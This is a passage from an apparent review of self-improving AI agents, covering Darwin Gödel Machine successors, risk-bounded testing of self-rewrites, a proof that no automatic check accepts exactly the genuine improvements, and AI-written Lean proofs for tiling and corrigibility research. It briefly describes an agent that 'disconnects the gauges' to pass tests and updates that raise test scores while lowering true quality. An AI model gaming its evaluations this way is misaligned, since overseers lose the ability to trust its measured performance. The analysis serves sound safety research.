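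### Stronger successors and the limits of testing

In the original system, people wrote the procedure that tells an agent what to improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let the agents rewrite that procedure as well. Scores on Polyglot rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, which was no better than the original system's results, but the method also worked outside programming. Accuracy in predicting a conference's decisions on research papers rose from 0 to 71 per cent, though part of this gain came from learning to give answers in the required format. Agents that had practised on paper reviews and robotics were also better at producing agents that grade mathematics. In the main experiments the tests and the method of choosing parent agents stayed fixed, and the researchers did not think they had shown self-improvement that speeds itself up.

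Earlier systems based each rewrite on one failed attempt at one task. The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can also compare an agent's attempts at several tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. It raised the score of an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent on Polyglot, and the resulting program reached 96.9 per cent with a different model. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), which compares such systems, lists 78.3 per cent for this system on a part of SWE-bench, against 50 per cent for the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Much of the difference may come from the newer model.

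These gains make it hard to argue that self-improvement has to wait for a theory of trust, but they do not settle Yudkowsky's 2013 worry that small risks add up over many rewrites. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by limiting the total risk. If the engineers will accept a 5 per cent chance of ever installing a harmful update, they can allow a 2.5 per cent chance of error on the first test, 1.25 per cent on the second, and so on, so that the sum never exceeds 5 per cent. Later updates then need stronger evidence, which requires more tests and leads the system to reject more real improvements. The limit also covers only the quantity that the tests measure, so an agent that disconnected the gauges could still pass.

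Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no automatic check can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. By a check they mean any program that reads the current agent and a proposed replacement and always answers "accept" or "reject". For any such check, one can write a replacement that works out the check's verdict on itself, then fails at its task if the verdict is "accept" and succeeds if it is "reject", so the verdict is wrong either way. Letting the check flip coins doesn't help if it must still be right at least two-thirds of the time, because an ordinary program could go through every possible sequence of flips and take the majority verdict.

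Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is old and the basic result is close to Rice's theorem. The result is useful here for comparing the two kinds of self-improving machine: Schmidhuber's, which misses good rewrites, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which may keep bad ones.

A perfect check is possible if a score from a test of limited length replaces true quality and the list of candidates is finite, because the check can run them all. But Moser and colleagues also constructed a series of updates in which every update raises the test score and lowers true quality. For example, if the engineers tested each new planner on one simulated week, every version might raise the pressure that week by wearing out the pumps a little faster. This is a good reason to want guarantees that go beyond tests, but so far the people who build these systems have turned to sandboxes, hidden tests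 and statistics for protection.

### AI systems that write proofs

The rapid progress in AI that persuaded MIRI's leaders to give up on this research has also made the research easier to do. In early 2025, Demski considered AI models worse than useless for work on tiling, because they would invent proofs that looked right but were not. By late 2026, AI systems could write long proofs that passed a line-by-line check by computer. A proof checker such as Lean removes Demski's problem because it rejects a plausible argument with a gap in it.

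The clearest use of this ability in this field is Demski and Berns's 2026 work on when one logical inductor should trust another, for which Claude wrote proofs in Lean. No AI system is publicly known to have solved any of the main open problems, such as proving that a realistic agent with limited computing power tiles, or designing a useful agent that meets all five of the 2015 shutdown conditions.

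The likelihood of such solutions depends on what has been holding the research back. In the 2025 discussion, another participant expected AI to become extremely good at proving theorems but was more doubtful that it would find good ways to state the ideas formally. Demski replied that both kinds of work were important, and that proving new theorems often involves inventing new concepts. He later found gaps between his intended results and the Lean proofs, which gives some support to the other participant's doubts.

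Corrigibility may benefit least, because even if a theorem prover confirms that the 2015 conditions conflict, people still have to decide how much they want an agent to give up to keep its shutdown button working.

AI systems have made proofs easier to produce, which is the best reason to reconsider MIRI's 2024 judgement that the work would take too long. There may still not be enough time, because the same systems also bring forward the date by which the work would have to be finished. Easier proofs also do not resolve Dewey's doubt about whether the theorems would apply to the systems people actually build.
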